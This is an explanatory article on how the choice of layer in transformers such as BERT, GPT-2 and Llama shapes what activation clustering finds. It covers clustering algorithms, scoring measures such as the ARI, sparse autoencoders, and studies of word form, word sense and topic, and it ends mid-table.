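# How the choice of layer shapes the concepts that clustering finds in transformers

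## What it means to cluster the activations of one layer

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current chatbots. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It then revises every vector in a series of steps called layers. A token's activation at a given layer is its vector at that layer.

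Clustering is one way to study what activations represent. Researchers collect the activations of many tokens at one layer, use an algorithm to group similar ones, and examine each group to find out what its members share. This is attractive for AI safety because researchers don't have to specify in advance what to look for, so a group might gather prompts with harmful intent, or answers meant to deceive, before anyone has labelled an example. But the same tokens fall into different groups at different layers, so researchers have to choose which layer to cluster, and that takes some knowledge of what a layer does.

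### Why one word has many vectors

The model stores one vector, called an embedding, for each token in its fixed vocabulary. When the word "bank" appears in a text, the model first looks up its embedding, which has 768 numbers in the base version of BERT, an older model from Google. Some models combine the embedding with a code for the token's position in the text, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes. Apart from that code, "bank" starts with the same numbers whether the sentence is about a river or a loan.

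Each layer then adds to the vector twice. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the arithmetic for models that, like GPT, predict the next token:

new vector = old vector + what attention adds + what the feed-forward block adds

Attention moves information between tokens. A layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel. For the token "bank", a head computes a weight for "bank" itself and for every token before it, and the weights sum to one. The head multiplies the vectors at those positions by a learned matrix and adds them up in proportion to the weights. The layer then adds the result to the vector for "bank". In "they dragged the boat up the bank", a head might put most of its weight on "boat", which would add information about boats to the vector for "bank".

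The feed-forward block processes each token separately. Ferrando and colleagues describe it as a store of learned patterns, each paired with a vector. When a pattern matches the token's current activations, the block adds the paired vector, scaled by the strength of the match. Because attention has already brought in some context from other tokens, a pattern can be something like "bank, near boats".

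Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. So a model with twelve layers has thirteen vectors for one occurrence of "bank": the embedding and one after each layer. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token. The final vector at "bank" therefore has to be useful for predicting the token that follows, which may have little to do with banks.

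"The output" means something different in BERT than in a chatbot, because BERT's attention runs in both directions and Google trained it to fill in missing words.

Elhage and colleagues point out that information added by a layer stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so a late vector may still contain the spelling of the word it began with. They also note that the stream at one token often holds information about other tokens. When we cluster activations, it is therefore a little misleading to think of the vector at "bank" as the model's representation of the word "bank". They worked mostly with toy models that had at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks. Full-size models have the same additive structure by construction, but the suggestion that some components clear out old information is tentative, because it rests on a few measurements.

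### From texts to named groups

The procedure has few steps, but every one of them involves a choice, and the choices shape what the clusters can be about.

A researcher first picks texts and token positions. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) started with 250,000 sentences of news, about five million tokens. They removed grammatical words such as "the" and "of", words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times, which left about 210,000 tokens. Where BERT had split a word into pieces, they averaged the vectors of the pieces. They then sorted the tokens into 1,000 clusters at each layer, an average of 210 tokens per cluster. Because no remaining word occurs more than ten times, a cluster of that size cannot consist of one word repeated. If its tokens are grouped by word form, the grouping must depend on a feature that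 different words share, such as an ending or a capital letter.

Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, used only the last token of each prompt. They gave models from the Llama and Mistral families 9,181 multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. In a model that predicts the next token, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole question. The model also produces its answer from that position. Each point in such an experiment represents a prompt, rather than a word as in the BERT experiment. If all the prompts end in the same token, that token's identity cannot separate them at any layer. The method therefore suits questions about a whole request, such as whether the user wants something harmful, but is poorly suited to showing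 grouping by word form.

The next choice is which layer to collect the vectors from, and at what point within it. Most recent models rescale each vector before a block processes it, which reduces differences in length between the vectors of different tokens. Doimo and colleagues collected their vectors after this rescaling. Collecting them before it would give different distances.

The algorithm runs separately on each layer and returns unnamed groups, which are slow to label. Three annotators read 279 of the 1,000 clusters from BERT's last layer, with the sentences around each word, and judged 243 of them meaningful. They needed 174 different labels. One cluster held decimal numbers used as percentages, and its nearest neighbour held decimal numbers used for sums of money. A part-of-speech tag for numbers would not separate the two. Many clusters received more than one label. Country names,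 for instance, share both a meaning and a capital letter, and it is impossible to tell from the cluster alone which of the two caused the grouping.

Dalvi and colleagues could not afford annotators for the other layers, so they compared the clusters with existing categories (parts of speech, common word endings, entries in a thesaurus-like database) and recorded the matches. Comparisons between layers in this line of work therefore rely mostly on categories chosen in advance, even though the clustering itself used none.

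### What the algorithms assume

**Ward's hierarchical clustering** starts with each vector in its own cluster. At each step it merges the two clusters whose union least increases the total squared distance between the vectors and their cluster's average. This favours compact groups and produces a tree, which the researcher cuts at the level that gives the desired number of groups. The tree also shows which groups would merge next. For example, the two kinds of decimal number were siblings in it. Memory use grows with the square of the number of vectors, and Dalvi and colleagues put it at about 400 gigabytes for 200,000 vectors.

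**K-means** needs the number of clusters in advance. It places that many centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the centres stop moving. The result depends on where the centres start, so researchers run it several times and keep the best one. According to the *Clustering* guide for scikit-learn, a widely used software library, the method assumes roughly round clusters and does badly with long or irregular ones. But it uses few computing resources. In *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2023) used it to cluster about 900,000 tokens, while Ward's method could handle only about 245,000 under the same memory limit.

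Dalvi and colleagues tried two standard statistical methods for choosing the number of clusters and found neither reliable. They settled on 1,000 because it avoided both huge clusters and many tiny ones. This is a sensible working rule, but a number chosen this way is not a count of the model's concepts.

**Density-peak clustering** looks for crowded regions. Rodriguez and Laio introduced the idea in *Clustering by fast search and find of density peaks* (2014). A cluster's centre is a point that lies in a denser spot than its neighbours and is far from any point in a denser spot than its own. Doimo and colleagues used a later version, described below.

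1. Estimate the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the data vary locally. A crumpled sheet of paper fills a three-dimensional room, but an ant on it can move in only two directions. The activations in this study had thousands of coordinates and an intrinsic dimension between 4 and 22.
2. Estimate the density at each point from the distance to its sixteenth-nearest neighbour. The density is *k*/(*NV*), where *k* is 16, *N* the number of points and *V* the volume of a ball with that distance as its radius. The volume depends on the dimension, which is why step 1 has to come first.
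3. Mark the points that are denser than everything around them as peaks, and give every other point the label of its nearest neighbour of higher density.
4. Compare each peak with the saddle, the densest point on the border between two clusters. If a statistical test cannot tell their densities apart, merge the clusters.

Density-based clustering can find clusters of any shape, and the data determine how many there are once the researcher sets how strict the test is. But the method needs enough points to estimate density. Doimo and colleagues cite evidence that these estimates are reliable in up to about 15 or 20 dimensions, and their own range extends slightly beyond that.

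The choice among these can change the groups, and how much it does is an empirical question covered later. All of them rely on the distance between activations, which adds up the differences along every coordinate, so a property that changes the vectors a lot will determine the clusters and obscure properties that change them only a little.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe avoids that problem by using labels. It is a simple classifier. The researcher gives it a few hundred activations of "bank", each marked "river" or "money", and it learns which combination of coordinates distinguishes the two and can ignore the rest. A probe may therefore easily detect a concept in a layer where the concept is too faint to form clusters. Dalvi and colleagues objected that a probe finds only what somebody thought to label, and that a powerful one may learn the task from its training labels, in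 which case its success is little evidence about the model.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary that it learns. One activation of "bank" might become the sum of a feature for riverbanks, one for nouns and one for the end of a sentence. An SAE can therefore give an activation several features, whereas the clustering described above puts it in exactly one group.

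### Scoring a clustering on eight words

Suppose a researcher has eight activations from one layer. Each comes from the final word of a text, and the last column gives the token that the model predicts next.

| Text | Word | Meaning | Expected next |
|---|---|---|---|
| on the left bank | bank | waterside | of |
| they dragged the boat up the bank | bank | waterside | full stop |
| a statement by the central bank | bank | money | of |
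| she paid the cheque into the bank | bank | money | full stop |
| along the eastern shore | shore | waterside | of |
| the swimmers reached the shore | shore | waterside | full stop |
| the state acted as a lender | lender | money | of |
| he repaid the lender | lender | money | full stop |

There are at least three reasonable ways to sort the eight occurrences. Sorting by word gives three groups, with four, two and two members. Sorting by meaning gives two groups of four and splits the occurrences of "bank" between them. Sorting by expected next token also gives two groups of four, but with different members, and puts the left bank of a river in the same group as a central bank.

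Say the algorithm returns the three word groups, and the researcher wants to know how well they match meaning. One common score asks what share of each cluster carries a single label. Dalvi and colleagues counted a cluster as a match at 90 percent. Hawasly and colleagues raised the bar to 95 percent and added coverage, the fraction of the labels for which at least one matching cluster exists. Their final score is the average of the two. In the example the "shore" cluster is all waterside, the "lender" cluster is all money, and the "bank" cluster is half and half. Two clusters in three match, both meanings have a cluster, and the score comes to 0.83. (Hawasly and colleagues also demand more than five different words per cluster, which a toy example cannot supply.)

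That looks like a good result for a clustering that ignored meaning altogether. The Adjusted Rand Index (ARI) is harder to please. It works on pairs. Eight items make 28 pairs. The word grouping puts 8 pairs together, six within "bank" and one each within "shore" and "lender". The meaning labels put 12 pairs together, six on each side. Both agree on 4 pairs: the two river banks, the two money banks, the two shores and the two lenders. If someone shuffled the items at random and kept the group sizes, the expected overlap would be 8 × 12 / 28, or about 3.43. The highest possible value in the formula is the average of 8 and 12, which is 10. The ARI is the overlap beyond chance as a fraction of the most there could be:

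ARI = (4 − 3.43) / (10 − 3.43) ≈ 0.09

A perfect match would give 1 and a random grouping about 0, so by this measure the word clusters match meaning little better than a random grouping would. Doimo and colleagues, who use the ARI throughout, also count the pairs that both groupings keep apart as agreements, but their formula gives the same number.

The expected-next-token grouping scores even lower, with an ARI of −0.17 against meaning and −0.22 against word, slightly below what shuffling would produce. A layer with a low ARI may therefore still be perfectly organized, but by a property for which the researcher had no labels.

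The ARI is also biased, because it penalizes splitting a label across clusters. Suppose the algorithm had returned four pairs: river banks, money banks, shores, and lenders. Each cluster would contain only one meaning, so the label-share score would be 1, but the ARI would be only 0.36 because the waterside words and the money words are each split across two clusters. With 1,000 clusters and a few dozen labels, as in the BERT work, the ARI would be low almost regardless of what the model had learned. It suits experiments with about as many clusters as labels.

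### The claim to test

A common summary is that clusters in early layers group text by form, those in middle layers by meaning, and those in late layers by the output the model is about to give. This is plausible because a token's vector is first looked up by the token's spelling, then gains context through attention, and is finally used to make a prediction.

However, this single sequence is inferred from two separate studies. Dalvi and colleagues clustered words in BERT and reported a move from word form to richer linguistic and semantic categories. Doimo and colleagues clustered whole prompts in much larger models and reported a move from the subject of a question to the letter of the answer. They found the subject groups in the early layers, where the summary suggests groups based on form. If the sequence holds, the same algorithm run on the same model should sort the eight words above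 into the three word groups near the bottom, the two meanings in the middle, and, near the top, one group where the model predicts "of" next and another where it predicts a full stop.

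## Early layers: clusters by word form, and by meaning that ignores context

The claim that early layers cluster by word form follows almost directly from how a transformer starts. Before the first layer runs, the four occurrences of "bank" among the eight words share one vector, apart from a code for position, so Ward's method can merge them with almost no increase in within-cluster variance. "Shore" and "lender" start from other vectors. With three clusters, the method will return the three word groups, whatever the sentences are about. Each layer then adds something different to each occurrence, and experiments need to measure how soon these additions outweigh what the occurrences have in common.

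### How long a word's occurrences stay together

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured this with self-similarity, the average cosine similarity between the vectors for all pairs of a word's occurrences at one layer. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. On average, self-similarity fell with depth in all three models studied, which were BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo (an older network that is not a transformer).

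The raw self-similarity score is misleading because the vectors of unrelated words also point in similar directions. In GPT-2, two random words had an average similarity of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and nearly 1 in the last layer. If random words score 0.99, a self-similarity of 0.95 means that a word's occurrences are less alike than two random words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random-word average at every layer. Newer models need the same correction. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports random-pair averages above 0.85 at mid-depth in every model of five families. In Llama models the average jumps at the second layer and then falls, according to *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), so an uncorrected score would be misleading in the early layers. The decline in self-similarity is also not smooth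 in every model. *Let's Play Mono-Poly* (2021) reports that the influence of context in BERT does not rise steadily from layer to layer.

A word's occurrences can form a group without being nearly identical. They only have to lie closer to one another than to other words, and Ethayarajh found that on average they did. Word groups are therefore compatible with another of Ethayarajh's results, that a single fixed vector per word would explain less than 5 percent of the variance among its occurrences, again after subtracting the figure for random words.

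Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, measured something closer to what a clustering algorithm works with. They treated all occurrences of a token as one cluster and split the variance of a layer's activations in two:

total variance = variance between tokens + variance within tokens

The variance of a layer's activations has two parts, the spread of the tokens' averages and the spread of occurrences around their own token's average. Ward's method builds clusters with little variance inside them, so if nearly all the variance lies between tokens, grouping by token is close to the best it can do. At the embedding, ignoring position codes, the variance within tokens is zero. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira computed about 12 million activations in six models from the BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 families, and found that the share of variance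 between tokens fell with depth. The largest of these models has 355 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

Words differ considerably in how much their vectors vary from one occurrence to the next. At layer 6 of BERT, the vectors for "once" had a variance of 254 around their average, and those for "winked" only 81, although the vectors were about equally long. Ethayarajh found the lowest self-similarity in words such as "the", "of" and "to". These words have few distinct senses but appear in every kind of sentence, so the variety of contexts seems to matter more than the number of meanings. Since Dalvi and colleagues removed grammatical words before clustering, the vectors for each word in their sample probably vary less than they would in ordinary text.

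The embedding soon becomes a small part of the vector. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) reports that the embedding in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, has a length of about 3.1. The sum of everything the network has added to it has a length of 6.3 at layer 1 and 9.7 at layer 23, and points partly in the opposite direction. *TIDE* (2026) treats this loss of token identity as a defect and proposes a model that supplies the identity again at every layer.

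The occurrences of a word probably still lie close together after a few layers because much of what the layers add also depends on the token alone. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, ran 38,000 prompts through several models and compared the vector at the last token with the vectors that single tokens get without any context. Of these, the vector for the prompt's own last token was often nearly the closest match. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, replaced the attention in each sentence with an average over a whole corpus, and could still predict how each token's average vector moves through models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B. The centre of a word group therefore moves from layer to layer, but mostly in a way that doesn't depend on any particular sentence.

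Still, a little context can probably be recovered after the first layer, well before it is strong enough to determine the clusters. *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and State, 2026) used 1,024 texts and six models with up to 8 billion parameters, and compared the last token's vector at each layer with the final-layer vectors of all the texts. After the first layer, the vector was already closer to its own final-layer vector than to the average of the rest. This advantage shrank but did not disappear when the comparison was limited to texts ending in the same token.

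### The clusters in BERT, layer by layer

Those measurements concern occurrences of one word, while Dalvi and colleagues examined which different words cluster together. They formed 1,000 clusters at each of BERT's 12 layers, with an average of at least 21 different words per cluster. They count a cluster as matching a category if 90 percent of its tokens have that label.

The table shows the depth at which each category matched best, the number of matches at layer 12, and the source of the labels. WordNet is a database that sorts words by meaning. LIWC is a set of word lists that psychologists use, with headings such as emotion, work, and space.

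| Category | Where it matches best | Matches at layer 12 | What determines the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared letter sequence | embedding, then falls steadily | 20 | spelling |
| Suffix | lower-middle layers | 5 | spelling |
| WordNet category | embedding and lower layers | 39 | word list |
| LIWC category | embedding and lower layers | 15 | word list |
| Part of speech | middle and higher layers | 297 | word in its sentence |
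| Semantic tag | middle and higher layers | 96 | word in its sentence |
| Grammatical role (CCG tag) | middle and higher layers | 87 | word in its sentence |
| Phrase type | middle and higher layers | 63 | word in its sentence |
| Capitalisation | rises with depth | 229 | spelling |
| First word of the sentence | last layers | 35 | position |

A cluster can match several categories, so the counts overlap. The depths come from curves that Dalvi and colleagues scaled to each category's maximum. The curves show where each category peaks, but a high point on one curve may represent far fewer clusters than a low point on another.

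Averaging word pieces can produce clusters of words that share a letter sequence. Suppose BERT splits "regretful" into "regret" and "ful", and "disdainful" into "disdain" and "ful". Both averages include "ful", so they are only half as far apart as "regret" and "disdain". Ward's method uses squared distances, which reduces the ratio to a quarter. Dalvi and colleagues attribute the early letter-sequence clusters to this splitting. Some of the apparent sensitivity to spelling therefore comes from the tokenizer and the decision to average.

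Clusters based on suffixes persist into deeper layers than clusters based on other letter sequences. A suggested reason is that a suffix often carries grammar: "ful" turns a noun into an adjective, whereas a sequence such as "ome" has no grammatical function. The peak in suffix clusters in the lower-middle layers may be particular to BERT, however. In RoBERTa and XLNet, two related models clustered in the same way, suffix clusters became steadily rarer with depth, although both models showed the same broad movement from shallow to linguistic categories.

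Early clusters reflect shared word pieces and, more loosely, suffixes, but the other kinds of surface form in the study, capitalisation and position, became more prominent in later layers. Clusters matched capitalisation least in the lower layers, and the match kept rising in higher ones. Dalvi and colleagues think BERT keeps this information because a capital letter in English often marks a name. The tokenizer may also play a part, since "Apple" and "apple" can be separate vocabulary entries, with no shared piece for "capital letter" that would group capitalised words in the early layers. BERT adds a code for position at the embedding layer, but no cluster there consisted of sentence-initial words. Those clusters appeared in the last layers.

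Human annotators looked only at the last layer, so nobody knows what share of the clusters at layer 1 they would have judged meaningful. The automatic labels for parts of speech, semantic tags, grammatical roles and phrase types came from classifiers built on BERT itself, so they may fit BERT's later layers a little too well.

### Meaning that ignores the sentence

The WordNet and LIWC categories, which group words by meaning, matched the clusters well at the embedding layer and less well after the middle layers. This does not fit easily with the summary that early layers group words by form and only later ones by meaning. Dalvi and colleagues inspected some of the clusters in the lower layers and found words for family relations in one and words for spatial directions in another. Layer 1 had a cluster of words for people, and layers 2 and 3 had clusters of emotional words.

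The last column of the table helps explain this. A word list gives "bank" the same label in every sentence, and the embedding layer gives it the same vector, so labels and vectors can match perfectly. In higher layers, the vectors for "bank" vary more with context while the label stays the same, so the match gets worse. Parts of speech show the opposite pattern because a word like "walk" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, and a vector that is the same in both cases cannot match both labels.

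On this reading, the later layers still capture meaning even though the WordNet curve falls, and the hand labels from layer 12 support that. Of the 174 labels the annotators needed, 152 were semantic, such as places in Germany, land animals and percentages, though their instructions told them to consider meaning first. Only 39 of the 1,000 clusters at that layer matched a WordNet category, so the later clusters evidently reflect meanings that a general word list does not contain.

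In *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics* (2020), Vulić, Ponti and colleagues tested word meaning across languages without clustering. They gave BERT models single words without context and compared the cosine similarity of word pairs with human ratings of how similar the two meanings are. The correlation with the ratings was 0.561 when they averaged the vectors over the layers up to layer 6, and 0.218 when they averaged over the top six layers. They also built bilingual dictionaries by matching the vectors of two languages, and the lower layers again scored higher, at 0.432 against 0.230. The similarity test uses only distances, with no trained classifier, so it bears directly on what a clustering algorithm would find.

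Averages over several lower layers, though, gave better results than the embedding layer alone, which suggests that the first layers improve the representation of a word's general meaning before they adapt it to a sentence. Adler and colleagues offer a plausible mechanism. They found that a model's average attention from one token to another closely tracks how often the two occur together. If so, early attention would on average add information about the words that usually accompany "bank" to its representation, whether or not those words appear in the sentence.

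Such meaning can look impressive and still be wrong for the sentence. Take the eight words at the embedding layer again, but ask for two clusters. Ward's method now has to merge two of the three word groups. Merging groups of *a* and *b* members whose averages lie a distance *d* apart adds this much to the squared distances within clusters:

cost = *ab* / (*a* + *b*) × *d*²

Suppose the training text used "bank" mostly in the financial sense, so that "bank" is 1 away from "lender" and 1.5 from "shore", while "shore" and "lender" are 2 apart. Merging "bank" with "lender" increases the within-cluster sum of squares by 4 × 2 / 6 × 1, or 1.33. Merging "bank" with "shore" increases it by 3, and merging "shore" with "lender" increases it by 4. The method chooses the smallest increase, which puts "bank" and "lender" in one cluster and "shore" in another. A reader would call the first cluster "finance",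 but it also contains the left bank of a river and a bank that someone dragged a boat up. Measured against the meanings in context, the clustering has an ARI of only 0.16.

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, separate the meaning fixed by the word from the meaning in use by simple subtraction. They average the vectors of "walk" over its uses as a verb and write the result as a sum:

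"walk" as a verb = overall average + what all uses of "walk" share + what all verbs share + a remainder

The remainder is the part specific to "walk" as a verb. Apart from position codes, it must be zero at the embedding, because the noun and the verb still have the same vector. In the six pretrained language models that Houghton and colleagues examined, the remainder was consistently present and grew across the layers. The models thus start with general information about the word and gradually add information about its use as a verb.

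In the early layers, a word's meaning seems to matter less than which word it is. *Lost in Context?* (2022) compared different words used in the same sense. In the bottom layers of almost all the models tested, these pairs had similarities of 0.3 to 0.7, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 in the top layers. Occurrences of the same word were already fairly similar in the bottom layers, which the study attributes to their shared spelling. Part of the rise may be unrelated to sense, because random words in BERT also become more similar in higher layers.

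In early layers, occurrences of the same word cluster together, and different words cluster by the pieces they share and by their usual meanings. The surrounding sentence makes little difference. This pattern applies to individual words, whereas Doimo and colleagues found that whole prompts group by subject in early layers.

### Features for single tokens

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) show a similar movement away from single tokens. The clearest numbers come from *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026), which studied a 14.5-million-parameter transformer trained on medical records. The model's tokens are coded events, such as a high result on a blood test or a dose of a drug. The researchers trained a separate SAE at each of ten depths. Each SAE has 3,072 features, of which 16 are active at a time.

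| | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Features that activate on one token type only | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Average number of token types per feature | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Features confined to one clinical category | 85.3% | 4.4% |

One feature at layer 6 responded to benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, a combination that is typical of patients sedated on a ventilator and that no single token represents.

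The layer-0 figures are partly to be expected, because an activation at that depth is little more than the embedding of its token. An SAE can therefore do well by memorising a small vocabulary, and this one reconstructed the activations almost perfectly. The change between the two layers is more informative, but it still calls for some caution because only 21 percent of the features reappeared when the researchers retrained the SAEs from other random starting points. An individual feature, such as the one for sedation, is therefore an illustration rather than a stable part of the model.

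In ordinary language models the evidence is more mixed. Dooms and Wilhelm examined a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small and found that features for single tokens were most common in early layers and features for pairs of tokens in later ones. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports consistent evidence. It estimated how much information a token's activation holds as the preceding text gets longer, and the amount levelled off sooner in shallow layers, possibly because they use less of that text. But even at layer 8 of 12, Dooms and Wilhelm could activate 76 percent of the features with a single token and no context.

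Broad features can also appear in earlier layers than narrow ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) studied 15 languages in Llama 3.2 1B. They found features shared by nine or more languages mostly in the early to middle layers, and features for one language mostly in the middle to late layers. They counted only features active on more than a tenth of the tokens in some language. This excludes nearly all single-token features, so the result applies to a different part of the autoencoder's dictionary.

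An SAE feature for a token is weaker evidence than a cluster that a layer groups activations by token. A feature for "bank" at layer 8 shows that the word's identity is recoverable there, but the activation may still lie closest to those of "lender" and "loan". A cluster directly reflects the distances between whole activations.

Frequency also affects the two methods differently. An SAE learns to keep its average error low on running text, where some short sequences occur millions of times as often as others. Dooms and Wilhelm argue that it therefore uses much of its dictionary for common tokens and pairs, regardless of what the model does with them. They estimate that 35 to 45 percent of the features in the public set mainly reconstruct common single tokens. A larger dictionary strengthens this effect because more tokens get their own feature. The BERT clusters avoid this problem because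 each word could enter the sample at most ten times, but researchers still chose the number of clusters, just as they choose the size of an SAE's dictionary.

Neither method alone can show that the model has learned anything. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia-70m, a small language model, and on a copy with random initial weights. The SAEs explained about the same share of the variance in both, because both models processed text with the same regularities. Clusters by word and by letter sequence would probably also appear in an untrained copy of BERT, because a random embedding still gives each token one fixed vector, and averaging still brings together words that share a piece. Clusters of family words should not appear, because random vectors for "aunt" and "nephew" would be no closer together than any other two.

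## Middle layers: what kind of meaning the clusters follow

Researchers commonly say that middle layers group text by meaning, but they use "meaning" for at least four properties, including part of speech, topic, word sense and meaning shared across languages. Clusters that follow one of these properties may separate words that share another. For example, a guidebook might tell visitors that there is a bank on the left bank of the river. Both occurrences of "bank" are nouns in a text about tourism, so clustering by part of speech or topic would keep them together. Clustering by sense would separate the financial institution from the side of the river. If the clusters followed meaning across languages, they would also group each occurrence with its Spanish translation, "banco" for the first and "orilla" for the second.

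The table shows where studies found each property. Relative depth is a layer's number divided by the model's number of layers.

| Kind of meaning | Relative depth | Model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | middle and higher layers | BERT (12 layers) | clusters of words |
| Word sense in context | 0.58 to 0.71 | BERT Large (24 layers) | clusters of nouns |
| Topic of a text | 0.09 to 0.16 with solved examples in the prompt, up to about 0.4 without | Llama 3 and Mistral (32 or 80 layers) | clusters of prompts |
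| Meaning shared across languages | early to middle layers | Llama 3.2 1B | SAE features |

These depths do not form a single middle band. Topic clusters appear earliest, even though topic seems the most abstract of the four. This is likely because vocabulary alone often indicates the topic. A question full of medical words, for example, is probably about medicine. To find the sense of "bank", however, a model has to combine the word with its surroundings.

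The evidence on grammatical role comes from the BERT clusters of Dalvi and colleagues. Grammatical clusters were still common in the last layer, so this evidence isn't specific to the middle layers.

The evidence on shared meaning across languages is indirect. Andrylie and colleagues counted SAE features, so their result shows that a shared meaning is recoverable, but the vectors for translations may still lie far apart. Doimo and colleagues cite Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), *The geometry of multilingual language model representations*, which found a gap between the regions that different languages occupy in multilingual models. Moving a vector across that gap roughly translates it.

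A gap of this kind can prevent a clustering algorithm from grouping words by shared meaning. Suppose the two senses of "bank" lie 1 unit apart within each language, while English and Spanish lie 2 units apart in a direction at right angles to the difference in sense. The English word for a riverbank is then 2 units from its Spanish translation but only 1 unit from the English word for a money bank. With the number of clusters set to two, Ward's method groups the words by language. If the researcher first subtracts each language's average vector, the gap disappears and the same method groups the words by sense.

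### Word senses in context

To cluster by sense, an algorithm has to separate different meanings of one word and group different words that share a meaning. For example, it should separate "trial" in a courtroom trial from "trial" in a trial of skill, and group the second with "test" in a test of strength. *To Word Senses and Beyond* (Liétard, Denis and Keller, 2024) calls this task concept induction and tries it on BERT Large.

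The study used 52,997 occurrences of 1,560 nouns, covering 3,855 meanings, from a collection of texts in which each occurrence is labeled with its WordNet meaning. The main method clusters the occurrences of each noun separately, averages the vectors in each cluster, and then clusters those averages across all nouns. One sense of "trial" can therefore join "test" while the other stays apart. A simpler version clusters all the occurrences at once.

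Liétard and colleagues averaged the vectors of four neighbouring layers for each occurrence. They compared layers 1–4, 8–11, 14–17 and 21–24 on a tenth of the meanings, and layers 14–17 gave the best result for every method. The paper doesn't report scores for the other three sets, so the size of the lead is unknown. Several layers, such as 12, 13 and 18, weren't in any set. The result therefore places word sense only roughly, somewhat above the middle of this model.

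They scored the clusters with a measure called BCubed, which copes better than the Rand index with many small clusters. Precision is high if nouns that share a cluster also share a meaning in the texts. Recall is high if nouns that share a meaning also share a cluster. The final score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best two-step method had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.60, for an F1 of 0.66. Giving every noun a single cluster of its own scores almost as well, at 0.61, because 88 percent of the meanings occur with only one noun. A method that split nouns into senses but never put two nouns in the same cluster scored as high as 0.71.

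The remaining 12 percent of meanings, which the texts express with at least two nouns, are a better test. The two-step method scored 0.62 on these, against 0.50 for one cluster per noun. A hypothetical system that was given the exact number of senses for each noun, but never joined two nouns, would score 0.56. So clustering by distance in these layers groups some synonyms together, although the gain is modest.

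Hierarchical clustering also sorted a noun's occurrences better when Liétard and colleagues clustered all nouns together instead of each noun alone. The match with the annotated senses rose from 0.77 to 0.80, and the correlation between a noun's number of clusters and its actual number of senses rose from 0.04 to 0.53.

They also labelled 123 of the clusters by hand, each with at least two nouns. Among clusters of exactly two nouns, 42 percent were synonyms, such as "necessity" and "need", and 8 percent were unrelated. Among clusters of four or more, only 17 percent were synonyms, and 48 percent were more loosely related, like "dirt", "sand" and "mud". Larger clusters thus group nouns more by topic and less by shared meaning. Fewer, larger clusters at the same layers would probably show a researcher a different kind of meaning.

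Depth may have a similar effect. Liétard and colleagues cite Chronis and Erk (2020), who found that in BERT, similarity of meaning shows best in moderately late layers and looser relatedness in the last ones. Vulić and colleagues got better similarity scores from lower layers, but they gave the model single words without a sentence. Such words have no context to select a sense, so the later layers have little useful to add.

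These clusters don't sort word senses reliably. In a final test, Liétard and colleagues matched pairs of occurrences of a noun to clusters to decide whether it had the same sense in both. They were right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For the eight words from the first section, clustering BERT Large at layers 14 to 17 would probably move the river banks closer to "shore" but might well not separate them completely from the money banks.

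### Exam questions that cluster by subject

The evidence on topic concerns whole prompts. In their exam experiment, Doimo and colleagues gave six models up to 200 questions from each of 57 subjects and varied what came before each question. Zero-shot prompts had no solved examples, and few-shot prompts began with one, two or five solved questions on the same subject. The researchers also fine-tuned a copy of each model on between 1,065 and 1,439 exam questions and gave it zero-shot prompts.

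With five examples, the clusters matched the subjects closely in very early layers. In Llama-3-8B, the ARI reached 0.82 at about layer 3 or 4 of 32. At that point, more than 80 percent of the prompts in 75 of the 77 clusters came from a single subject. The ARI peaked at 0.72 near layer 7 of 80 in Llama-3-70B, and at 0.63 near layer 5 of 32 in Mistral.

Without examples, the ARI stayed below 0.27. In Llama-3-8B it formed a low plateau that lasted until about layer 13, so no single layer was best. Each added example made the peak higher and narrower and moved it to an earlier layer.

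The five-shot clusters also formed larger families. Doimo and colleagues built a tree of the clusters, joining those with the densest border between them first. Medicine ended up near biology, philosophy near jurisprudence and moral disputes, and machine learning near computer science. Clusters in the other models formed similar families.

How closely the clusters match subjects depends on *Z*, the strictness of the test that merges neighbouring peaks, and it depends on *Z* much more without examples. At *Z* = 0, every peak counts as a cluster. The figures are for Llama-3-8B.

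| Setting | No examples | Five examples | Fine-tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
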